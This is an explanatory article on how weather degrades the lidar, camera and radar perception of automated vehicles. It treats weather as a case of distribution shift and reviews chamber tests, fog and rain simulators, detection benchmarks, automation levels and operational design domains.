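# Weather failures in driving perception and what they show about distribution shift

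## How driving perception works and what distribution shift means

Automated vehicles sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software trained on recorded drives uses the readings to estimate where other cars, pedestrians and lanes are. Snow, rain, fog and glare change the readings, which can then differ from anything in the recordings. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use.

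Weather is a good case for studying distribution shift because physicists understand fairly well what fog does to light, and meteorologists measure fog independently of any car. It also matters in practice, since US regulators have investigated crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is moving into colder cities.

### From sensor reading to braking

Suppose an automated vehicle is following 30 m behind another car. In the classical design, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the data pass through a chain of separate modules. The lidar sweeps its surroundings with laser pulses about ten times a second. Pulses that reflect off the back of the car ahead, kerbs, walls and the road surface produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. A neural network called the detector turns the point cloud into a list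 of boxes, each with a class, a position, a size and a confidence score. The tracker matches the new box for the car with its boxes from earlier sweeps and calculates the car's speed from its change in position. A prediction module predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory that keeps a safe gap, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

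Errors early in the chain can affect every later module. If the detector misses the car on one sweep, the tracker can usually carry the old box forward. If the misses continue for two seconds, the tracker may drop the car, and the planner then treats the lane as empty. The modules also pass on little information about the quality of their evidence. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a joint design for detection and prediction, notes that the interfaces often carry only selected descriptors such as position and velocity. With only that input, a planner cannot distinguish a box based on a hundred laser points from one based on six.

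Newer systems increasingly replace the chain with one network that runs from sensor input to driving commands. Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that such systems still have internal structure. Developers train all of it toward the final driving behaviour. Joint training may preserve evidence that a box would discard. It can also leave outsiders without a list of boxes to check against the truth, which is probably one reason so much of the public evidence on weather concerns separate detectors.

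### What the sensors measure

A lidar emits short pulses of near-infrared light and computes distance from the time each echo takes to return, as Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues explain in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023). An echo from an object 30 m away arrives 200 billionths of a second after the pulse leaves. Most automotive lidars work at a wavelength of 905 nm and some at 1550 nm. The sensor also records the strength of each echo.

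A lidar records fewer points on an object the farther away it is. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the lidar used for the popular KITTI driving dataset, takes measurements about 0.17° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, according to Yang and Bos's *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026). At that spacing, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high gets roughly 140 points at 30 m and 35 at 60 m, before weather removes any.

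A camera records the brightness and colour of visible light (roughly 400 to 700 nm). It depends on the sun, street lamps or headlights for that light. A single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer how far away a car is.

Automotive radar emits radio waves at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. It measures distance and, from the frequency shift of the echo, closing speed, but it gives a much coarser outline of the car than lidar does. Radar works better than lidar in fog because fog droplets are much smaller than its wavelength and barely disturb the waves. The droplets measure about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, according to *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which presents a simulated dataset of foggy drives. They are about as large as lidar's wavelengths or larger, so they scatter its light strongly.

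### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with reference boxes around the real objects. In a scene with four cars, for example, a detector might output five boxes. Three match cars closely enough to count as true positives. The other two are false positives, one on a snowbank and one near the fourth car but too far off to match it. The fourth car therefore has no matching box and counts as a false negative. Detection benchmarks leave out true negatives, which would be places with neither a car nor a box, because a street has no definite number of such places.

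Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, here three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, here three out of five, or 60%. Both depend on the confidence score a box needs to count. A strict threshold leaves few boxes, most of them right, and loosening it finds more cars but also produces more false alarms.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one score. If the five boxes, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision is 1/1 when the first car is detected, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth car is never detected and contributes zero, so the average over the four cars is 0.69. Benchmarks sample the precision-recall curve differently, so AP figures from different protocols are not directly comparable.

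AP gives the same weight to every labelled car it counts. Missing a car in the vehicle's own lane lowers the score as much as missing one parked at the far end of the street, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that detection metrics may be only weakly related to what planning needs. The score also depends on which labelled cars are counted. Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson (2025), in *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, kept only labelled boxes with more than ten lidar points, so a car with ten or fewer could not count as a miss. Panwar and colleagues use the same labels for the clear and foggy versions of each scene, so a car that vanishes in the fog still counts against the detector.

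### Distribution shift in symbols

Write x for the sensor reading and y for the scene, meaning what is really on the road. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), and the data in use follow P_use(x, y). Under distribution shift the two differ. Covariate shift is the special case in which the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for a given input stays the same. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) writes it, in slightly different notation, as:

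P_train(x, y) = P_train(x) · P(y | x)

P_use(x, y) = P_use(x) · P(y | x)

The factor P(y | x) is the same in both lines. A detector trained mostly on motorway drives and then used in a town may face something close to this. Readings of pedestrians become more common, but a reading that indicated a pedestrian on the motorway still indicates one in town.

Covariate shift is comparatively easy to handle. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper on medical predictions, explains that a model able to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs needs no correction for covariate shift, given enough training data. If the model is too rigid to represent that relationship, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions helps.

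Weather often breaks the assumption that P(y | x) stays fixed. Consider a patch of lane 30 m ahead from which the lidar receives no points at car height. In clear air, this almost certainly means that the patch is empty. In fog, it may instead mean that the fog has blocked the echoes from a car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car occupies the patch 10% of the time, and that the lidar misses a car there 1% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in dense fog. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a car given no points is then about 0.1% in clear air and about 6% in fog, which is more than fifty times as high for the same reading.

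*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when x causes y. In driving, y causes x, because the scene (y) and the weather together produce the sensor reading (x). Fog changes P(x | y), the distribution of readings for a given scene, and P(y | x) generally changes too.

Fog also leaves other traces in a point cloud, such as a mass of false points close to the sensor, so a whole foggy scan looks different from a whole clear one. If x stands for the entire scan, P(y | x) could still be stable. That stability helps little in practice if the training data contain no scans like the foggy one, because the detector has had no chance to learn P(y | x) for it, and reweighting clear-weather scans cannot supply the missing examples. The foggy scan is then an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data by some stated measure of likeness. A detector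 that judges each patch mainly by the points inside it also discards the information in the rest of the scan, so covariate shift no longer holds in the fog example. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines the general question of whether covariate shift survives when the inputs carry less information.

### Three kinds of weather failure

The formal definitions do not tell an engineer what to fix. For that it is more useful to sort weather failures by their cause.

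**Information loss** means that weather has removed the signal, so no software can recover the object from that sensor reading. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the effective range of an HDL-64 lidar fell to 25 m once visibility dropped below 40 m. The car at 30 m is then out of range, and more training data can't help the lidar detect it. The vehicle needs a different sensor, such as radar, or a speed low enough to stop within the remaining range, and in the worst case it should not be driving.

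**Unfamiliar input** still contains the signal, but in a form the model hasn't been trained to handle, so more training data can help. Gupta and colleagues trained 4DenoiseNet, a neural network that removes snowflakes from point clouds, on a dataset called SnowyKitti and tested it on scans from real winter drives in Michigan. The network did worse overall than the best hand-written filters, which they attributed mainly to the difference in snowfall between the two datasets. The remedy is training data closer to the conditions of use, and this data can be simulated. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculated what clear-weather scans would have looked like in fog and trained detectors on the result. Those detectors did better in real fog.

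In **a changed road scene**, the world itself is different, as when snow hides lane markings or ice lengthens braking distances. The sensor readings may still be perfectly accurate. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 m to brake to a stop on dry asphalt (a friction coefficient of 0.7) and about 98 m on ice (a coefficient of 0.1). If the planner uses the dry-asphalt distance on ice, the car will hit a stationary vehicle 30 m ahead, however well the detector works. The remedies are mostly outside the detector, and include estimating road friction, driving more slowly and leaving longer gaps. When lane markings are hidden, the car can instead use a stored map or the path of the vehicle in front.

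One snowstorm can cause all of these at once. The line between information loss and unfamiliar input depends partly on the equipment. Hahner and colleagues calculate a case in which thick fog returns a stronger echo than a solid object at 30 m. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo then records the distance to the fog and misses the object. Some lidars can also report the last echo of each pulse, which may still come from the object.

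### How much light gets through fog

WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, gives the basic law. After a distance d, the fraction of a light beam that remains is

exp(−σd)

where the extinction coefficient σ expresses how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light per metre. The contrast of a dark object against the horizon shrinks by the same factor. Fog both weakens the light from the object and scatters daylight into the line of sight, so a distant black car turns as pale as the sky behind it.

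Visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object has fallen to 5% of its original value. Setting exp(−σV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/σ, or about 3/σ. The 5% threshold is a convention, and an older proposal of 2% would make visibility in the same fog about 30% longer. WMO uses 5% partly because pilots have to pick out runway markings, which have less contrast with their surroundings than an object has with the sky. Weather stations usually measure a close equivalent, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength, as the UK's Met Office explains in *How we measure visibility*.

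If the car 30 m ahead is in fog with a visibility of 50 m, the extinction coefficient is about 3/50 = 0.06 per metre, the value Panwar and colleagues use for dense fog. Light travels one way to the camera, so exp(−0.06 × 30), or about 17%, of the contrast survives. A lidar pulse travels to the car and back, 60 m in all, so exp(−0.06 × 60), or about 3%, of the pulse survives compared with clear air. At 50 m, the figures drop to 5% for the camera and 0.25% for the lidar.

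These percentages do not show which sensor works better, because a lidar supplies its own light and can detect faint echoes. Whether 3% is enough depends on how sensitive the receiver is and how strongly the fog itself reflects. The calculation also assumes that the fog is uniform and that σ is the same for infrared and visible light. WMO advises more care with visibility values in rain and snow, where the simple relation between visibility and transmitted light is less reliable.

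### Supervised driving, driverless driving and the operational design domain

Who must act when the sensor signal weakens depends on the type of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts systems into levels. The US road safety regulator NHTSA adopts these levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes.

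Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. SAE calls this "supervise", which includes correcting the system as well as watching it. Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on these terms, even though the software can often complete a whole trip without intervention. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within certain conditions and the people inside are passengers, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 5 system would drive in all circumstances.

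In fog, a Level 2 driver can notice that the road is no longer visible and must respond, whether or not the car gives a warning. Nobody on board a Level 4 vehicle has that duty, so the vehicle needs degradation detection, software that checks whether the sensor data is still good enough for the system to drive safely. If it isn't, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as a stop at the roadside. Degradation detection also matters at Level 2 because drivers can become complacent, which SAE International gives as a reason for monitoring them.

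The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, including weather, in which an automated driving system is meant to work. One of SAE's examples is a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, on roads with good lane markings. Weather is an awkward condition to include because it can change during a trip, as when fog forms. Under SAE's standard, a sudden change in the weather does not necessarily take the vehicle out of its ODD, and the system itself determines when the change calls for a fallback. In another SAE example, a Level 3 system that requires visible lane lines loses them briefly and continues by using a map and the vehicle in front as guides. If the lines disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over.

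Regulators are starting to require a written ODD. A draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to describe the weather and lighting in which their systems will operate, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A description such as "fair weather" is hard to enforce. Manufacturers can make it testable by tying it to a quantity such as visibility in metres, but the vehicle can stay within that limit only if it can estimate the quantity while driving.

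## Lidar in fog and rain, measured and simulated

A manufacturer that sets a minimum visibility for its vehicles has to know what their lidar can detect at that visibility. Some researchers send laser pulses through artificial fog and rain and measure what comes back. Others take scans from clear days and calculate how fog or rain would have changed them. This simulation takes few resources and now supplies many of the standard tests, so its accuracy matters.

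### What fog and rain do to a laser pulse

Allowing for the light lost on the way out and back, Hahner and colleagues give the strength of the echo from a solid object at distance R, in slightly different notation, as

P = K · ρ · exp(−2σR) / R²

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, σ the extinction coefficient of the air and K a constant for the sensor. In clear air σ is practically zero, and doubling the distance from 30 to 60 m cuts the echo to a quarter. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, the same doubling cuts it to 0.7%. Once the echo sinks below the receiver's noise, the point disappears from the scan, which is information loss.

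Fog also produces false points when the light it reflects, called backscatter, is stronger than the echo from an object behind it. Backscatter comes from all the fog in front of the object but is strongest near the sensor. In one foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues examined, the road had a hill on its left and open space behind a guardrail on its right. The false points appeared only on the right, where no solid object returned a competing echo. Such points are unfamiliar input unless they replace an object's echoes.

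Rain has far fewer drops than fog. Teufel, Volk and colleagues give typical densities of 100 droplets per cubic centimetre for fog and 0.001 for rain in *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations*. A drop much larger than the laser's wavelength removes light from an area of the beam about twice the drop's cross-section. At these densities, fog droplets 0.01 mm across give a visibility of roughly 190 m, and raindrops 1 mm across give about 1.9 km. Rain therefore weakens the pulse much less than fog. Its false points come from single drops and are scattered through the scan, whereas dense fog tends to produce a wall of points near the sensor. Gupta and colleagues note that very heavy artificial rain can look like fog where the spray nozzles produce mist.

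Rain has other effects that fog mostly lacks. A film of water makes the road more like a mirror, so it reflects much of the pulse away from the sensor, and some road points are lost along with the information they carried. Weaker echoes from the points that remain seem to be less of a problem. Gupta and colleagues tried setting all intensities in their noisy scans to one value, and separately tried shuffling them at random, and found almost no change in detection scores. They used only one detector, though, and intensity can still help in recognising reflective signs and clothing.

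Spray from tyres forms clusters of lidar points behind moving vehicles. A detector trained without spray may mistake a cluster for an object, so the problem is mainly unfamiliar input, although thick spray also hides whatever is behind it. Spray returns very faint echoes, which can help identify it. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) reports spray intensities of only about 0.002 to 0.003 in the Waymo Open Dataset.

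Drops on the sensor's window cause missing points and weaker echoes. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* that the extent depends heavily on the window's surface material. The missing points are lost information, but in this case an engineer can address the cause, for example with a better coating.

### Chamber tests

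Fog chambers let researchers hold the weather fairly steady and repeat a measurement. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found major problems with all current designs. They note that lidars usually already operate at the eye-safety limit, so manufacturers cannot simply increase the laser power. The echo formula also implies that in fog with a visibility of 50 m, ten times the power adds less than 20 m of range. Still, according to Dreissig and colleagues, lidars at 1550 nm appear to perform better in heavy fog than those at 905 nm, because they emit more power.

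In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) varied the fog density at a French weather facility run by the research body Cerema. They then trained a model to predict the lowest visibility at which their type of lidar could still measure a distance. Setting an operating limit requires a number like this, but no single value works for a whole vehicle, because the lidar receives much more light back from a reflective sign than from a dark coat.

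### Driving past signs in artificial weather

Kim, Park and Kim (2023) measured how much a sign's material affects lidar detection in rain and fog, in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*. They fitted a Hyundai Tucson with a 32-channel, 905 nm lidar and drove it along a South Korean test road with built-in rain and fog equipment. Beside the road they placed square signs, 60 cm wide, made of five different materials. They recorded each sign at distances of 10 to 50 m, in clear air, four rates of rain and three densities of fog, with five drives per condition. The rain and fog were artificial, and the fog contained glycerin.

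The table gives the average number of lidar points on each sign at 30 m. If some of the five drives returned no points, a number in brackets shows how many did.

| Weather | Retroreflective film | Aluminium | Steel | Plastic | Black sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 23.8 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Rain, 20 mm/h | 23.6 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Rain, 30 mm/h | 23.4 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 (2) |
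| Rain, 40 mm/h | 23.8 | 10.8 (4) | none | 3.5 (2) | 6.7 (3) |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 22.4 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 | none |
| Fog, visibility 50 m | 21.4 | 7.7 (3) | none | none | none |

Retroreflective film, which sends light back towards its source, kept at least 74% of its points in every condition and at every distance. Steel, plastic and black sheet disappeared at 30 m in the densest fog. Road signs and number plates are retroreflective, but a pedestrian's clothes usually aren't, so a test that relies on retroreflective targets will overstate what the lidar can detect.

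The losses were often abrupt. At 40 m the steel sign returned about 12 points in rain of 20 mm/h and none at 30 mm/h. The detection threshold helps explain this, because a weakening echo still counts as a point until it falls below the threshold. For aluminium at 30 m, rain of 30 mm/h cut the recorded intensity to 28% of its clear-air value but left 91% of the points. A falling intensity can therefore give warning before points are lost. However, in clear air the aluminium sign's recorded intensity rose from 7.5 at 10 m to 178.5 at 40 m, so the sensor evidently adjusts the values and they do not measure echo strength directly.

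The averages also appear to leave out drives that returned no points. For steel at 20 m in the densest fog, the study lists 104% of the clear-air count, but that figure comes from one drive out of five. Counting the other four as zero would give 21%. Rain does not obviously explain some of the other results. For example, the plastic sign at 10 m returned 18 points in clear air and 68 in rain of 30 mm/h.

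Gupta and colleagues cite a survey reporting that even heavy rain does not substantially affect lidar performance. Kim and colleagues' results agree with this for retroreflective film but clearly contradict it for steel. They also cite an earlier simulation in which rain of 45 mm/h removed 45% of lidar points. In their measurements at 40 mm/h and a distance of 30 m, losses ranged from none for the film to complete for the steel, so a single average percentage is a poor guide to whether the lidar will detect a particular object.

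### How much rain was there?

The stated rainfall rate in a rain test may also be wrong. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects calibration results from two European facilities. At CARISSMA in Germany, a setting of 50 mm/h produced about 31 mm/h on average, and a setting of 25 produced about 17. At Cerema's platform, a setting of 175 produced about 139.

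Artificial rain is also uneven. For *REHEARSE-3D*, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) recorded a large lidar and radar dataset under sprinklers on the CARISSMA outdoor track. With the sprinklers set to 10 mm/h, the measured rate varied from 8 to 14 mm/h over the first 80 m and fell below 2 mm/h beyond that, partly because of wind. A pulse aimed at a target 100 m away would have passed through several rates. The rate can vary even over a few metres. Xia and colleagues sampled an artificial rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 m, and the two most suitable paths through it corresponded to about 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of real rain.

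Differences in the size and distribution of drops may be one reason why rain studies disagree. Xia and colleagues compare four studies. Two found that both point counts and intensities fell in rain. A third found that echoes weakened but point counts hardly changed with the rain rate. In the fourth, counts fell at medium to high rates and then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, where the researchers had changed the nozzles and therefore the size and distribution of the drops. A simulator fitted to any one of these experiments would reproduce effects specific to that facility's drops as well as the general physics of lidar in rain.

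### From lost points to failed software

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues at Örebro University in Sweden examined how much the damage to the scan affects the software that uses it. They tested a detector, filters that remove false points, and programs that work out the vehicle's position. They used real recordings for rain but found too little real driving data in dense fog, so they applied Hahner and colleagues' simulator to scans recorded in clear weather.

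The filters differed widely in how many fog points they found. A simple filter that removes isolated points found only 18%, because fog points lie close together and resemble a surface. A newer filter, DSOR, which adapts its threshold to distance, found 98%. It also deleted 15% of the points on real objects, and the farthest remaining point was about 60% closer than before. Filtering therefore cleaned up the area near the car but lost distant objects, and the detector's scores improved only within about 10 m of the sensor.

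Positioning held up well in rain. The program compared each scan with a map made in clear weather, and its typical error was 12.6 cm in mild to moderate rain and 12.9 cm in sunshine. In simulated dense fog it failed completely. Filtering the scans made it work again, with a typical error of 18 cm, but its worst error was more than 2 m. The harder task of building a map while driving failed in dense fog for all three programs tested. Filtering let one of them finish, but its typical position error was at least 289 m, compared with 17 m in sunshine. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to too few usable points remaining. Because the fog was simulated, how realistic these failures are depends on the simulator.

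### Adding fog to a clear scan

Hahner and colleagues' method of 2021 treats every point in a clear scan separately:

1. Choose a visibility V. This fixes σ and the strength of the backscatter.
2. Take a point at distance R with recorded intensity i, and calculate its weakened intensity, i · exp(−2σR).
3. Calculate the fog's own echo along the same line, in steps of 10 cm from the sensor to the object, and find its peak.
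4. If the fog's peak is weaker than the object's echo, leave the point in place and give it the weakened intensity.
5. If the fog's peak is stronger, move the point to roughly the distance of that peak and give it the fog's intensity. A random factor between ½ and 2 scatters the moved points, which would otherwise form a neat circle around the car.

A final step stretches the intensities to the sensor's full scale, because the real sensor adjusts its gain in a way the manufacturer has not disclosed. The labelled boxes stay where they were.

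The physics is sound, but the method assumes uniform fog and gives all objects the same reflectivity, which the researchers tuned until the intensities resembled those in real fog. It starts from the points in a clear-day scan, so it can't create false points where a pulse went into open sky and returned no echo. Yet open directions are where Hahner and colleagues saw the most false points in real fog. The method also never deletes a point, so an echo too faint for a real sensor can stay in the scan at its correct position, and a detector that relies little on intensity could still use it.

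To test the method, the researchers trained five detectors on clear scans with simulated fog mixed in, then ran them on real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset (also called DENSE). The table shows average precision for cars at the middle difficulty level. The first three columns of scores are for detectors trained only on clear scans.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, after training with simulated fog |
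|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 39.1 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |

Training on simulated fog raised every detector's score in dense fog by 1 to 5 points. Dense fog had lowered the scores by 31 to 39 points, so the training recovered between 3% and 13% of the drop. Results in light fog were mixed. The recovered part of the drop was presumably due to unfamiliar input. Much of the rest may be due to information loss, but these scores are not enough to prove it. The simulated fog may have been too unlike real fog for the detectors to improve more, and the clear and foggy test scans show different streets and traffic.

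In the same experiment, the lidar recorded both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. Hahner and colleagues discarded every point that did not appear in both sets, since such points must be noise. This raised the clear-trained detectors' scores for cars in dense fog by less than one point. Some noise will have passed the filter, but the small gain fits the view that missing points did more harm than false ones.

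### Adding rain

Simulating rain requires modeling individual drops, so Teufel and colleagues fill the space in front of the sensor with random spheres up to 6 mm across. They replace each laser beam with a bundle of about 100 rays, because a real beam widens with distance. If more than 15% of the rays hit drops, the program moves the point to the drop that accounts for most of the hits, or deletes the point if no single drop does. These false points get at most 0.5% of the maximum intensity, which matches what the researchers found in recordings of artificial rain. Points on real surfaces keep 90% of their intensity, to allow for wetness.

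Fog has too many droplets for this approach, so the same team uses probabilities fitted to fog-chamber recordings. The fit depends on how one measures the similarity of two point clouds. At a visibility of 80 m, the model that best fits the recordings under one measure moves or deletes about 70% of points at 10 m from the sensor, while the best fit to the same recordings under the other measure changes about 42%.

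Some newer simulators learn the effect of weather from real scans. *WeatherGen* (2025) uses a generative model and shows that its snow scans are closer to real ones than those from a physics simulation. A detector was trained on a set of 3,469 clear scans, with 256 replaced by scans with generated weather, and tested on real fog, rain and snow. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines learning with physical equations for rain and snow and also reports better detection. It leaves weather that changes over time to future work. Learned simulators can reproduce effects that nobody has written into an equation, but they need real examples, which are scarcest for the most severe weather.

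### Benchmarks with simulated weather

In 2023, two groups used simulators like these to build standard tests. *Robo3D*, by Kong, Liu and colleagues, applies eight kinds of corruption, each at three severities, to scans from well-known driving datasets. Three are weather effects: fog (simulated with Hahner and colleagues' method), snow and wet ground, but not falling rain. The others include interference between lidars and missing beams. One of the benchmark's scores, the resilience rate, is the average score on corrupted scans divided by the score on clean ones. A detector that scores 80 on clean scans and 60, 50 and 40 at the three severities has a resilience rate of 50/80, or 62.5%.

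*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covered cameras as well as lidar. It used 27 corruptions, most of them in five severities, including snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. Its version of the KITTI dataset is called KITTI-C, a name another group also uses for its own version, so two KITTI-C scores may come from different tests. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar benchmark with 25 corruptions.

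The two 2023 benchmarks have different but compatible findings on whether better detectors are more robust. Dong and colleagues found that scores on corrupted data rise with scores on clean data, while Kong and colleagues found that resilience rates stay flat or even fall as clean scores rise. A better detector can still score higher than others under corruption while losing just as large a share of its clean score.

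The real fog scores in the table above show something similar. The five detectors rank almost the same in dense fog as in clear air, with only the last two changing places, but the gap between the best and the worst grows from 3 points to 11. So the clear-weather ranking predicted the ranking in fog fairly well but gave little indication of how badly the weaker detectors would do.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

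Scores on simulated weather have since become high and fairly uniform. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports lidar-only mean average precision (mAP, the average of AP over object classes) of 65.0 in simulated snow, 64.0 in rain and 63.9 in fog on nuScenes-C, one of Dong and colleagues' test sets. Adding a camera raises the scores to between 68 and 69. On KITTI-C, the new method improves on an earlier one by less than 0.4 points in every kind of weather, so the scores now do little to distinguish good detectors.

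Losses appear less uniform in real fog, where PV-RCNN lost 7 points in light fog and 31 in dense fog. Dong and colleagues' standard score averages over all severities, which can hide a large drop at the most severe level. A manufacturer choosing a minimum visibility for operation would need the score at each severity.

Several recent studies therefore test on real weather as well. *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) studies segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every lidar point. The usual score, mIoU, measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap. The paper's method, trained on clear scans and tested on SemanticSTF, a set of real scans in bad weather, beat a common baseline by 14.1 points in light fog, 12.7 in snow, 9.7 in rain and 8.6 in dense fog. The gain was smallest in dense fog,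 as one would expect if more of the signal is missing there. *Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports an especially large gain, of 41.2 points, for people. Both methods also beat their baselines on simulated weather, so at least the direction of improvement was the same in simulated and real weather.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Weather-Robust LiDAR Perception*, try to repair the scan before the detector receives it. Their network learns from pairs of clear and artificially degraded scans. On simulated weather it undid more than 60% of the geometric damage, whereas filters that only remove noise undid about 30%. The paper also reports better detection in real rain, fog and snow. Such a network can fill gaps in a surface if some of its points remain, but it cannot recover a car that returned no echo. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic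 Diffusion Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that robustness often stays limited once weather has badly damaged the lidar data, and uses radar.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

In simulation, the clear and foggy versions of a scan show exactly the same scene, so any difference in the score comes from the simulated fog. Real recordings almost never allow this comparison. Labels from the clear scan remain correct even for a car that is missing from the foggy version, whereas a person labelling a real foggy scan may not be able to find the car. The researcher can also choose the severity and produce rare conditions on demand. *WeatherGen* notes that collecting and preparing even a thousand or so real scans in bad weather takes years.

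There is less evidence that the scores carry over to real weather. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a gap but state that detectors performed consistently on simulated and real bad weather. For cameras, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found that models which did better on simulated corruptions were also more robust to real rain, snow and fog. Both findings support using simulation to compare models, but a safety limit depends on the actual score, and neither finding shows that a model scoring 64 in simulated fog would score 64 in real fog.

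More often, researchers compare the scans themselves. *Sunshine to Rainstorm* (2024) compared 10,000 scans from each of three rain simulators with scans from real rain. SPRAY differed greatly from real rain in both intensities and point counts, because it does not calculate the intensity of raindrops or remove echoes too weak to register. LISA matched the number of points fairly well at 30 to 40 m but much less well at other distances. The paper's own simulator came closest. Sun and colleagues used LISA to make their simulated weather, so their 60% figure partly measures how well the network undoes the changes LISA makes to a scan.

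Most simulators describe fog by its visibility alone, although two fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes and so reflect different amounts of laser light. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that accuracy for cars fell by about 10% when the simulation included the droplet sizes typical of dense advection fog, which forms as moist air drifts over a cold surface. The simpler simulation had therefore overestimated accuracy. Because this comparison is between two simulations, the error relative to real fog could be larger.

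A more direct test would run one detector on the same scenes in real and simulated weather of the same measured severity. Raisuddin and colleagues have data for something close to this in rain. They recorded scans under sprinklers and simulated rain at the same nominal rates on clear scans of the same track. They also restored the pulses that had returned nothing, so that a simulated raindrop could produce a point where the clear scan had none. But sprinklers are not natural rain, their actual rate may differ from the nominal one, and the benchmark measures how well raindrops are removed from the scan, not how well cars are detected.

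Simulators also tend to add one effect at a time, while a real downpour combines falling drops, a wet road, spray and a wet sensor window. When they add weather to a recording of a sunny drive, the speed, traffic and gaps between cars stay the same. In Gupta and colleagues' real recordings, the car averaged 26 km/h in heavy snow and 35 km/h in sunshine. The slower driving in snow probably helped the positioning software, since successive scans overlapped more.

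## Cameras, radar and sensor fusion in bad weather

Sensor fusion combines readings from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the scene. Radar waves, for example, pass almost unaffected through fog that blocks most of a lidar pulse, so fusion should make up for some of what each sensor loses. How much it helps depends on how each sensor fails and whether several fail at once.

### How weather degrades an image

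Fog reduces contrast. An ordinary 8-bit camera records brightness in 256 steps. If the recorded values are proportional to brightness and a pedestrian's coat is 50 steps darker than the wall behind it in clear air, fog with a visibility of 50 m shrinks the difference to about 8 steps at 30 m and about half a step at 75 m. At 30 m, software can stretch the remaining contrast, although this also amplifies the noise. At 75 m, the coat and the wall will often have the same value, so stretching can't recover the difference. The same fog can therefore cause unfamiliar input nearby and information loss farther away.

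Falling rain leaves streaks in camera images. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 m/s, so it travels 6.5 cm during a 10 ms exposure. The streaks change from one frame to the next, so software can partly remove them by comparing frames. Drops on the lens or windscreen are harder to deal with because they stay in place. They are too close to be in focus, so each one becomes a blurred patch that can hide a distant car.

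Snow on the lens blocks the camera's view. When it settles on the ground, snow also changes the road scene by making the road and the pavement the same colour and hiding the kerb between them.

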